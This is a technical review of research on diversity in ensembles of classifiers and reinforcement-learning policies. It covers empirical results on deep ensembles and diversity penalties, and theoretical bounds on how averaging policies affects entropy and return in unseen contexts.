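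The second experiment shows that an ensemble's vote can be less accurate than its members when some pairs of members are more alike than others. In one ensemble, pairs of members disagree on 51% of inputs on average, more than the 48% expected from independent members of the same accuracy. Yet the vote is right on only 17 of the 30 inputs, one fewer than each member alone. Members 1 and 2 disagree on only 8 inputs, but each disagrees with member 3 on 18 or more. Members 1 and 2 are therefore often wrong together, and they outvote member 3 on 8 inputs where it alone is right.

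In the breast cancer data, ensembles that were less diverse by two measures tended to gain slightly more from voting. The gain had a correlation of 0.18 with the double-fault measure and 0.35 with a measure of how unevenly errors fall across inputs. For both measures, a higher value means less diversity.

The double-fault measure did far better at predicting accuracy itself, with a correlation of −0.95 for bagged neural networks on one data set. But inaccurate members are wrong together more often, so the measure partly counts their individual errors. Shipp and Kuncheva, who compared ten measures on two benchmark data sets, likewise found that only measures indirectly connected to accuracy correlated reasonably well with the majority vote. Kuncheva and Whitaker still supported building diverse classifiers, but concluded that nobody had yet found a useful way to measure diversity.

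### Deep networks that differ without encouragement

The classifiers in these studies were small. For large neural networks, the usual method is the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks with the same architecture, each trained separately, starting from different random weights. These networks can all be trained on the same data, so it was not obvious why averaging them worked so well.

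Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) offered an explanation in *Deep Ensembles*. They measured how similar the networks' predictions were and found that different random starting weights tend to produce quite different functions, while several popular alternatives yield only variations around one solution. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still explains deep ensembles this way, and adds that researchers commonly use five networks because adding more brings diminishing returns.

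### One large network instead of several small ones

A fair comparison for a deep ensemble is a single network with the same resources. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) note that in many settings one large network performs about as well as an ensemble with a similar total number of parameters. They ask whether the ensemble still has any advantage, particularly on data that differ from the training set.

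The experiments used ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three trained on the larger ImageNet. They compared ensembles of four or five networks that differed only in their random seeds with more than 200 single networks. The shifted test sets contained newly collected images of the same classes, images from another source, and images with added blur or fog.

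One experiment compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, a common image classifier, with a single wider network. It measured their Brier scores, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Both scored about 0.084 on the ordinary test set and 0.210 on CIFAR10.1, a newly collected version of it. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 on much the same images. The correlation between their improvements across images was 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1. Abe and colleagues found this about as similar as one would expect from two ensembles, or two single networks, of matching performance.

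Abe and colleagues mainly tested for effective robustness, which means doing better on a shifted test set than accuracy on the ordinary test set predicts. Among single networks, ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost exactly, so the networks lie close to a line when one is plotted against the other. If networks with 95% accuracy on the ordinary set typically reached 85% on the shifted one, an ensemble with 95% and 88% would be effectively robust. The ensembles lay on the same line as the single networks, and the fitted coefficients differed by at most 1%. The same held for probabilistic scores and for ensembles that combined different architectures of similar accuracy. Ensembles did beat their own members on shifted images, but by no more than a better single network would have done.

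They also examined whether members disagree more on unfamiliar images. The uncertainty of a prediction can be measured as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, and an ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{ensemble uncertainty} = \text{variance among members} + \text{average member uncertainty}$$

If two members assign probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) to two classes, their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble's prediction is (0.7, 0.3), with an uncertainty of 0.42, and the difference of 0.08 is the variance between members. This variance was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, but it was nearly the same for both among images with the same average member uncertainty. The members disagreed more on shifted images because each was less certain, and a single network's output can also show that uncertainty.

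Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, because it is not always easy to build one large network that performs as well as an ensemble.

### Rewarding and penalising diversity

None of those ensembles trained with a diversity term. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles with such a term and varied its strength, $\kappa$. Positive values encourage diversity, negative values discourage it, and at $\kappa = 0$ each network trains alone. One of their four losses extends the regression loss that Brown and colleagues studied to classification, and measures diversity as the mean member loss minus the ensemble loss. The other three use the variance of the members' probabilities for the correct class or a divergence between their predictions.

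Most ensembles had four members. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18 and DenseNet. The comparison is always with the same ensemble trained at $\kappa = 0$.

| Networks | Diversity encouraged | Diversity discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 56% of 82, unchanged in 40%, better in 4% |
| Large | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 |

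On ImageNet, ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy when trained independently. Encouraging diversity lowered accuracy to 71.10% at $\kappa = 0.5$ and 70.16% at $\kappa = 0.9$. Mildly discouraging diversity, at $\kappa = -0.1$, gave 71.37%.

Abe and colleagues also confirmed that the terms encouraging diversity in training made the members differ more on test images, so the large networks got worse as they became more diverse. The pattern was the same on CIFAR10.1. Of all the supervised experiments, this comes closest to testing Yang and colleagues' claim about unseen states, and the result for large networks was negative.

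A diversity term can hurt an ensemble of large networks because these networks already classify many images correctly and confidently. Suppose four members all give the correct class a probability of 0.98. They can differ much more only if some of them become less sure. If one drops to 0.60, the ensemble's probability falls to 0.885, and the others cannot make up the loss because a probability cannot exceed 1. An ideal diversity term would act only on images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the images where the term had increased diversity most. Small networks have the same problem, but they make more mistakes and are less confident, so they have more to gain.

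If this explanation is right, regression should be different, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Large regression ensembles could indeed benefit from training that encourages diversity. Training classifiers with a loss that discourages very confident predictions also reduced the harm from encouraging diversity.

An ensemble can be more diverse without having worse members, for example if it mixes architectures that are about equally good. Abe and colleagues formed 1,050 such ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet. At the same average member loss, these mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of a single architecture. But the best ensembles contained the best networks, which differed little from one another, and this was also true on shifted images. Among random forests, by contrast, the most diverse forest performed best. As the researchers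 made ResNets wider, diversity first rose and then fell, while the ensemble kept improving.

### Disagreement relative to error

Members that disagree on 6% of inputs may have a lot to gain from voting or very little, depending on how often they are wrong. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, therefore divide the disagreement rate, averaged over pairs of members, by the average error rate. They call this the disagreement-error ratio (DER). The ensemble improvement rate (EIR) is the share of the average member's error that a majority vote removes. For $K$ classes they prove that:

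$$\text{DER} \ge \text{EIR} \ge \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{DER} - \frac{3K-4}{K}$$

With two classes, the right-hand side is DER − 1. If the members disagree on 6% of inputs and err on 20%, the ratio is 0.3, so voting can remove at most 30% of the error and the vote is wrong on at least 14% of inputs. If they disagree on 6% but err on only 5%, the ratio is 1.2, so voting must remove at least 20% of the error and the vote is wrong on at most 4% of inputs.

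The result requires a condition called competence. Roughly, when the members are split, the majority must be right at least as often as it is wrong, however close the split. Competence also guarantees that the vote is no worse than the average member. Three members whose errors always occur in pairs violate the condition, because the majority is wrong whenever they disagree. Theisen and colleagues checked the condition on held-out data for image, text and tabular tasks, and it held in all of them.

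They also found that ensembling helped less once the members were large enough to fit their training data perfectly. At that point the ratio of disagreement to error fell from above 1 to below 1, sometimes sharply. Only ensembles of decision trees kept their advantage. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' finding, reached by a different method, that large networks disagree too little, relative to their errors, for voting to change much.

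### Members that fake diversity

In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), Jeffares and colleagues report that ensembles trained jointly on the ensemble's own loss generally do worse than ensembles of independently trained members, even though joint training directly optimises the predictor people will use. They trace this to learner collusion, in which members inflate their apparent diversity without learning anything different.

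If ensemble members move apart around the same average, the ensemble's loss stays the same, but their offsets may not cancel on a new input. Suppose two members both predict 1.1 when the correct value is 1.0, then one adds 5 and the other subtracts 5. Their ambiguity rises from 0 to 25, but the ensemble still predicts 1.1. If the second member subtracts only 4 on a new input, the ensemble predicts 1.6 and its squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.36. Jeffares and colleagues found that this collusion had a catastrophic effect on generalisation, and their first attempt to prevent it failed.

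EPPO, Yang and colleagues' method, also trains its members jointly. Its loss includes each member's PPO loss as well as the ensemble's, which should penalise members that drift far from good behaviour. An increase in measured diversity is still weak evidence that the members have learned different things.

### Results from 2026

*Wrong Together* (2026) studied an ensemble of models that simulate users and found that the models shared 58% of the error variance, which averaging cannot remove. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members and found that disagreement identified 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. Neither study added a diversity term. The 2026 survey of uncertainty methods cites Abe and colleagues as a caution against treating deep ensembles as the gold standard.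 The 2023 experiments on encouraging diversity therefore remain the most direct evidence, and the newer results give no reason to interpret them more favourably.

### Applying the results to policies

Ensembles of policies, like ensembles of classifiers, need to be compared with a larger single network. Researchers could also measure a counterpart of effective robustness by plotting return on new levels against return on training levels for many single policies and checking whether ensembles lie above the trend. This would work poorly in games where most policies reach nearly the maximum return in training, because their points would cluster at one end of the graph.

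The explanation for why diversity terms harm large classifiers applies only partly to reinforcement learning, because it assumes one correct answer. In an open part of a maze, going left and then up may be as quick as going up and then left, so one member can prefer left and another up without either doing worse. At a junction with only one way to the cheese, a member whose policy moves away from the others' has to give more probability to a wrong turn. A diversity term rewards both kinds of difference equally, so its net effect depends on how many states of each kind the game has.

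It is also unclear whether a policy resembles the small networks or the large ones. On training levels, where the diversity term is applied, it may be confident and nearly always right, as large classifiers are. On new levels of Heist it does no better than chance, so there are far more errors to correct than in the image experiments. Even on CIFAR10.1 the networks kept most of their skill, with a Brier score of 0.210, against 0.9 for giving all ten classes the same probability. Theisen and colleagues verified competence on held-out data, but it could easily fail to hold in a game where every member plays badly.

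A classifier's errors also count equally, whereas how much a policy's error matters depends on what follows. If an agent needs 50 steps to finish a level and any mistake is fatal, reducing its error rate from 2% to 1% per step raises its chance of finishing from 36% to 61%. In Maze, the mouse can turn round after a wrong turn, so the same improvement may save it only a few steps, which hardly changes the return at a discount of 0.999.

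## What theory proves about ensembles of policies

The ambiguity decomposition guarantees that the squared error of an average of several predictions is no higher than the members' average squared error. Ensembles of policies have no such guarantee for return, and an ensemble can earn less than any of its members. Three papers bear most directly on whether differences among policies help. Yang and colleagues prove that averaging policies makes the result more random. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an agent with few training contexts should sometimes vary its actions, and they give a lower bound on an ensemble's return that weakens as its members diverge. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that averaging more copies of a good agent tightens a bound on its return in new contexts. None of these results shows that making members more different raises the return in unseen states.

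### When predictions become actions

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle. One policy steers 30 degrees left, another steers 30 degrees right, and both get past. Their average steers straight ahead and hits the obstacle.

The ambiguity decomposition still holds here. If the target is 30 degrees to the left, the members' squared errors are 0 and 3,600, with a mean of 1,800, and the averaged action has a squared error of 900. The averaged action's error is lower than the members' mean error, but it is the only one of the three actions that crashes. Squared error grows with distance from a single best value, whereas the return in this example is high at two steering angles and low between them.

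This problem also occurs when a single network is trained to copy human demonstrations. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block to a target without touching an obstacle in between. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left around the obstacle and half went right, and a network trained with squared error learned to push the block forward into it. *ODE Policy* (2026) describes the same failure and avoids it by adding a component that commits each short sequence of actions to one route.

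Those networks averaged over demonstrations. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) comes closer to an ensemble, because its robot controller proposes several candidate actions. Executing a weighted average of the candidates succeeded less often than executing the highest-scoring one. One reason is that candidates may approach an object from different directions. Another is that some actions do not average sensibly. Headings of 350 and 10 degrees both point almost due north, but their average, 180 degrees, points south.

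It is unclear how often this matters in practice. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that averaging several actions sampled from one robot policy left its success rate largely unchanged. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) found little sign of conflicting actions in common robot benchmarks, probably because there are too few demonstrations, relative to the size of the observations, for two to show the same situation. But these results concern samples from one policy or demonstrations of one task. Policies that learn separately by trial and error may settle on different routes more often.

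Other ways of combining continuous actions reduce the risk. *SEERL* (2020) lists three alternatives to averaging: voting among groups of similar actions, finding the point where the proposed actions are densest, and eliminating actions according to their distance from one another. If three members propose 30 degrees left, 28 degrees left and 30 degrees right, the average is about 9 degrees left, which may still hit the obstacle. The densest point is near 29 degrees left.

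### How a choice changes the next state

With discrete actions, mean aggregation averages the members' action probabilities, so the ensemble never produces an action between left and right. The drawback is that drawing an action from the averaged probabilities is the same as picking a member at random, following it for one step and then picking again.

Suppose that getting round the obstacle takes three steps in the same direction, and that one member always goes left and the other always goes right. Each member always succeeds alone. The ensemble goes left or right with equal probability at each step, so it takes all three steps in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. If both members instead continued in the direction of the first step, the ensemble would always succeed. The outcome therefore depends on how each member acts in states that only the other would reach alone.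 A member may never have seen those states in training, so an ensemble can bring its members into unseen states even in a level they all trained on.

The performance difference lemma shows how such differences add up over an episode. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with expected returns $J(\pi)$ and $J(\pi')$:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

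Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that $\pi'$ visits, with later states counting for less. The advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how much more return the agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$ than from following $\pi$ from $s$ onward. The average runs over the states that $\pi'$ reaches, so one different choice also changes which later choices matter. The factor in front is 1,000 at Procgen's usual discount of 0.999, so a small loss at every step can become a large loss of return. Ghosh and colleagues and Weltevrede and colleagues both rely on this lemma.

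Yang and colleagues also warn that good policies can form a poor ensemble, especially if a task has many solutions and the members train separately. This is why EPPO's training objective includes the loss of the ensemble itself.

### Averaging makes a policy more random

Yang and colleagues' theorem concerns entropy, which measures how random a choice is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

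Entropy is zero when a policy always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. By the theorem, if a single policy and the $K$ members all come from the same distribution of policies, the expected entropy of the averaged policy $\hat\pi$ is at least that of the single policy.

The proof subtracts the members' mean entropy from the entropy of their average. Rearranging the logarithms gives:

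$$H(\hat\pi) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(\pi_k \,\|\, \hat\pi), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

KL divergence is never negative, so the difference can't be negative either. The quantity on the right is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the members' average KL divergence from their mean. Yang and colleagues needed only the fact that it is never negative, but its size is exactly the amount of randomness that the members' differences add.

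The three members at the maze junction illustrate this:

| | Left | Right | Up | Entropy | KL divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.856 | 0.047 |
| Member 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.943 | 0.068 |
| Member 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.394 | 0.279 |
| Mean of the members | | | | 0.731 | 0.131 |
| Averaged policy | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.862 | |

The averaged policy's entropy equals the members' mean entropy plus their Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.731 + 0.131 = 0.862). Like ambiguity, the divergence measures how much the members differ from the ensemble and depends only on their outputs, so the equation holds in any state, including unseen ones. But ambiguity reduces the ensemble's error, whereas the divergence makes the averaged policy more random. The equation does not include rewards or correct actions, so it cannot show whether the added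 randomness is useful.

Yang and colleagues interpret the result as better exploration during training, because a more random agent tries more actions and may find rewards sooner. This is plausible when rewards are rare. However, randomness at each step does not guarantee that the agent visits more places. A mouse that picks left or right with equal probability at every step of a long corridor follows a maximum-entropy policy, but it tends to stay near its starting point.

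The theorem also does not include EPPO's diversity term, which penalises overlap between members. For each pair, the term multiplies their probabilities for each action and adds up the products. Suppose two members each give 0.5 to left and 0.5 to right. Their overlap is 0.5 and their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0. If training makes one always go left and the other always go right, the overlap falls to 0 and the divergence rises to 0.693, the maximum for two members. The averaged policy gives 0.5 to each direction in both cases, and the members' average entropy falls by exactly as much as the divergence rises. The diversity term can therefore make members differ as much as possible without changing the ensemble's behaviour in that state. It also undermines the comparison with an ordinary PPO policy, since members trained with the term no longer come from the same distribution as a policy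 trained alone.

Differences among policies can also make training less efficient. In *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026) analyse a setup in which a leader policy learns from data that several follower policies collect. The leader weights each action by its own probability of taking that action divided by the follower's. If the leader gives two actions 0.5 each and the follower gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the ratios are 0.56 and 5. The few samples of the second action then have a disproportionate effect on the estimate, and 100 samples from the follower give only about as precise an estimate as 36 from the leader itself. PPO clips extreme ratios, which adds a bias.

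Shitanda and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between a follower and the leader sets an upper bound on the average deviation of these ratios from 1. They conclude that followers should explore close to the leader, and add a separate reward that stops them from becoming identical. EPPO reduces this problem because the ensemble policy collects all the data. The ensemble policy's probability for an action is at least $1/K$ of any member's, so with four members no ratio can exceed 4 at the start of an update. Both arguments concern how well the policies train, which may have little to do with how they act in new contexts.

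### Why a new context is like a partly hidden one

Ghosh and colleagues' theory concerns unseen contexts and includes a situation in which varied actions help. In their example, a zoo robot that cannot be sure of reading a new map correctly is in the same position as an agent that cannot observe part of the state.

To make this precise, Ghosh and colleagues start with a prior distribution over the decision processes that the agent might face. The training contexts rule out some of these and leave a posterior distribution over the rest, written $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is what the agent learned in training. They then define a new task. At the start of each episode, chance draws one process $\mathcal{M}$ from the posterior. The agent acts in it without knowing which one it is. A task with such hidden information is a partially observable Markov decision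 process, or POMDP. Because the hidden part comes from epistemic uncertainty, Ghosh and colleagues call theirs the epistemic POMDP. If the prior is right, the expected return in new contexts equals the return in this task:

$$J_{\text{epistemic POMDP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

The proof follows directly from the definitions. In an ordinary decision process, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. In a POMDP, the best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may need to act at random. Standard training can therefore make an agent generalise badly by steering it towards the wrong kind of policy, even if its network recognises new images as well as could be expected.

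Their example is a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and names its type. A wrong guess costs 1 and leads to another guess at the same picture, and a correct guess ends the episode. For a picture from the training set, the best policy always gives the correct label. For a new picture, suppose the agent's training supports three labels with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These strategies differ greatly in the number of wrong guesses to expect, without discounting:

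| Strategy | Probability of guessing each label | Entropy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the likeliest label | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Unbounded |
| Guess in proportion to the probabilities | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Guess in proportion to their square roots | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 1.04 | 1.68 |
| Guess each label equally often | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 2 |
| Try the labels in order, eliminating wrong ones | Depends on earlier guesses | | 0.5 |

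Elimination makes no wrong guesses with probability 0.6, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.5. Trying the most likely labels first is the best possible order, but the agent must remember its earlier guesses. An agent that keeps repeating the most likely label never succeeds if that label is wrong, which happens 40% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues end an episode after 20 guesses, which would limit this agent's average to 8 wrong guesses.

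Now take a policy without memory that guesses label $y$ with probability $q_y$. If $y$ is correct, it needs $1/q_y$ guesses on average, of which all but the last are wrong. With $p_y$ as the probability that $y$ is correct, the expected number of wrong guesses is:

$$\sum_y \frac{p_y}{q_y} - 1$$

Guessing each label with its own probability makes every fraction $p_y/q_y$ equal to 1, so three labels give 3 − 1 = 2. The sum is smallest, given that the $q_y$ must add up to 1, when $p_y/q_y^2$ is the same for every label. This makes $q_y$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$ and gives 1.68. In ordinary classification, where only one guess counts, the best policy is to always guess the most likely label.

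An ensemble can supply this randomness. Suppose ten members are each sure of one label, with six choosing the most likely label, three the second most likely and one the least likely. Mean aggregation guesses in proportion to the probabilities and makes 2 wrong guesses on average. If the most likely label is wrong, a majority vote repeats it forever. An ensemble whose members all chose that label would do the same, although each member might be as accurate as before. This is the strongest theoretical argument that differences among policies help in unseen states.

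The argument holds only if the members disagree in the right places and by the right amount. On a familiar picture, every member should give the same label, and an ensemble that guessed equally among three labels would make 2 wrong guesses instead of none. Even on the new picture, more randomness helps only up to a point, as the entropy column shows. A diversity term applied to training states rewards disagreement where the agent has the least reason to be unsure.

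### Where disagreement among members is not enough

Ghosh and colleagues construct a maze in which following a fixed route and moving at random at every level both fail. At each of $n$ levels the agent goes left or right. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right of the last level, and an agent that ends anywhere else returns to the top. The best policy without memory chooses a side at random at the top and then keeps to it, so each attempt succeeds half the time.

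If an ensemble has one member trained for each possible goal, and one goes left at every level while the other goes right, their averaged policy moves at random. With ten levels, each attempt by the averaged policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. At a discount of 0.999 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the best policy has an expected return of 0.98, each member 0.50 and the averaged policy 0.09. This is the obstacle problem again, and here the ensemble does much worse than either member. Choosing one member at the top of the maze on each attempt and following it to the last level would earn the full 0.98.

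Disagreement also reflects only which action each member prefers, not how much reward is at stake. Suppose doing nothing earns 0, while some action earns 1 in 99% of the processes that fit the training data and loses 200 in the other 1%. The action is optimal with probability 99%, and 99 of 100 members would choose it. But its expected reward is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, so doing nothing is better, and even choosing between the two with equal probability would halve the expected loss.

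In some cases no member would ever take the best action. Let two processes be equally likely:

| Action | Reward in process A | Reward in process B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A member trained on process A always chooses switch 1, and a member trained on process B always chooses switch 2. A vote or an average of the two never chooses to stay, although staying is the only choice that does not lose reward on average. The two members disagree completely, but their disagreement does not indicate which action is safe. For the robot, looking through every window is the same kind of safe action, and members trained to read maps perfectly would have no reason to learn it.

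### A return guarantee that weakens with disagreement

In practice nobody can compute the posterior, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with $K$ sampled processes $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_K$ and train one member $\pi_k$ on each. Let $\pi$ be any single policy, such as the combined one, and let $r_{\max}$ be the largest reward in absolute value. If no policy has memory, the average return of $\pi$ over the sampled processes satisfies:

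$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_{\mathcal{M}_k}(\pi_k) \;-\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)}\Big]$$

In each term of the last sum, the state $s$ comes from those that member $k$ visits in its own process.

The proof bounds how much of each member's return in its own process is lost when $\pi$ replaces that member. The performance difference lemma writes this loss in terms of advantages. No advantage exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss at each state is at most this limit multiplied by twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of actions. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence.

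The guarantee is therefore strongest when the members do well and one policy can imitate them all. When $\pi$ is the average of the members, the penalty uses the same divergences as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The differences between members that add exploration in Yang and colleagues' theorem weaken the guarantee here.

A weaker guarantee does not prove a lower return. In the guessing game, the ten members that are each sure of one label lie far from their average, yet their average does much better on a new picture than any policy that repeats one label. The bound is also loose. In Maze, with a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.999, the factor in front of the penalty is about 14 million, while the return can never exceed 10. The advantages in Maze cannot exceed 10 either, which reduces the factor to about 14,000. Even then, the bound is useful only if the average square root of the KL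 divergence is below 0.0007, and for the three members at the junction it is 0.34. Ghosh and colleagues write that they were not looking for the tightest bound.

They also prove that training the members jointly, to maximise their returns minus a sufficiently large penalty of this form, gives the best possible combined policy for the sampled processes. The proof compares the solution with an ensemble of identical copies of that best policy, which have no penalty, so the solution must do at least as well. Identical members are therefore one of the solutions. The members are useful because they divide a difficult problem into ordinary training tasks, and the theorem does not require them to end up different.

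How the theory bears on unseen contexts depends on the sampled processes. In the algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues derive from the theory, each process is a random selection of the training levels, so the bound applies to returns on levels that at least one member has trained on. It extends to new levels only if a member facing a level missing from its own sample is in much the same position as the ensemble facing a new level.

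### A bound for ensembles of distilled policies

Weltevrede and colleagues directly bound the return in test contexts, for a narrower kind of task. Their ensemble consists of students that copy one trained agent, the teacher, on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights.

The theory applies to tasks with a symmetry. In one example, a robot arm has to reach a goal, and the contexts differ in where the arm's shoulder lies on a circle around the goal. If the whole scene rotates, the best joint movements stay the same. The agent trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and the test uses any position on the circle. A student that learned to ignore rotation would succeed at all of them.

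Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy and $\hat\pi$ the average of $K$ students. With probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, the shortfall in test contexts satisfies:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_{\hat\pi})\big)}\left(\delta\, C_1 + \frac{C_2(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{K}}\right)$$

The constants $L_R$, $L_T$ and $L_{\hat\pi}$ limit how sharply the rewards, the dynamics and the student ensemble's actions can change as their inputs change. $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the network architecture, the training data and the states that an optimal policy visits in the test contexts. $C_2$ also depends on the networks' random starting weights and on the chosen probability.

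The quantity $\delta$ measures how well the training data cover the symmetry. It takes the test rotation that lies furthest from any training rotation and measures the distance between the two as matrices. If the angle between them is $\theta$, that distance is $2\sin(\theta/2)$:

| Training positions | Largest angle to the nearest one | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.77 |
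| 8 | 22.5° | 0.39 |

The first of the proof's three steps is about an ensemble of infinitely many students. Gerken and Kessel proved in 2024 that if the training data contain every state in all four rotated versions, this ensemble's average output is exactly the same for all four versions of any input, including inputs far from the data. For other rotations, the output changes by at most $\delta$ times a constant. Every state that an optimal policy visits in the test is a rotated version of a training state for which the students have learned the right action, so the infinite ensemble's action in that state is close to optimal.

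The next step replaces the infinite ensemble with $K$ students. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, the outputs of separately initialised students are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on the infinite ensemble's output. Their average therefore has $1/K$ of one student's variance, and its typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$. This part of the bound falls to 32% of its single-student value with ten students and to 10% with 100. The last step uses the performance difference lemma and the smoothness constants to bound the lost return in terms of the error in the action.

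The theorem needs strict assumptions:

- The students are infinitely wide networks that train with squared error until they fit the data exactly.
- The policies are deterministic, and an action is a single number.
- The teacher acts optimally in the training contexts, though it may be arbitrarily bad elsewhere.
- The states that an optimal policy visits have the required symmetry, and the training states include every version in a smaller, finite set of the symmetries.
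- Rewards, dynamics and policies change smoothly, and $\gamma L_T(1+L_{\hat\pi})$ is less than 1.

The last condition is strict. If the dynamics never move nearby states further apart, so that $L_T$ is 1, then at a discount of 0.999 $L_{\hat\pi}$ must be about 0.001 or less, which means that the policy hardly reacts to changes in the state. Smoothness also excludes the obstacle example, where a small change in steering angle can decide whether the car crashes. In any case, the students face no conflict between left and right, because they all copy one teacher.

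Weltevrede and colleagues point out that a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a better policy, since the bound may be too large to be informative. They test the two changes that should reduce the bound, more students and more varied states, in experiments that violate many of its assumptions. The bound also compares the students with an optimal policy, so it does not show that they outperform their own teacher.

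The two terms in brackets correspond to the two parts of the variance of a supervised ensemble whose members train on the same data. All the students share the error in $\delta C_1$, so adding students does not reduce it, and only wider coverage of the training states does. The other term comes from the students' random starting weights, and averaging over enough students removes it. Differences among the students are therefore noise in this theory. A diversity term that spread them further around the same average would increase $C_2$ and loosen the bound. A diversity term that made their errors cancel might reduce the noise that remains in a small ensemble, but the students would no longer be independent, so the proof would not cover them.

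## How the diversity of policies is measured

Researchers who add a diversity term to the training loss have to check whether it made the ensemble members more different, and the result depends on how they measure difference. Yang and colleagues compared the members' preferred actions. Others compare full action probabilities, the routes that policies take, or the activity inside their networks. These measures can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

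### Action disagreement

Yang and colleagues' measure is action disagreement, the share of comparisons in which two members prefer different actions:

$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{|M|\,K(K-1)}\sum_{s \in M}\sum_{i \neq j}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_a \pi_i(a \mid s) \neq \arg\max_a \pi_j(a \mid s)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is a set of states, $K$ is the number of members, and the term in brackets counts 1 if the two preferred actions differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose three members choose between left (L) and right (R) in four states:

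| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | L | L | R | R |
| Member 2 | L | R | R | R |
| Member 3 | L | R | L | R |
| Pairs that differ | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The members differ in 4 of the 12 comparisons, so action disagreement is 33%.

Yang and colleagues credit the idea to *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Shann and colleagues, 2018). That method trains one agent rather than an ensemble, and rewards it for moving away from its own recent policies so that it explores more. Its loss uses KL divergence for discrete actions and squared distance for continuous ones, both of which take more than the preferred action into account.

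Action disagreement is a common way to compare classifiers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, lists churn, jitter and Hamming prediction differences as other names for it. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) measures it as Hamming distance to check that an agent's test partners behave differently from its training partners.

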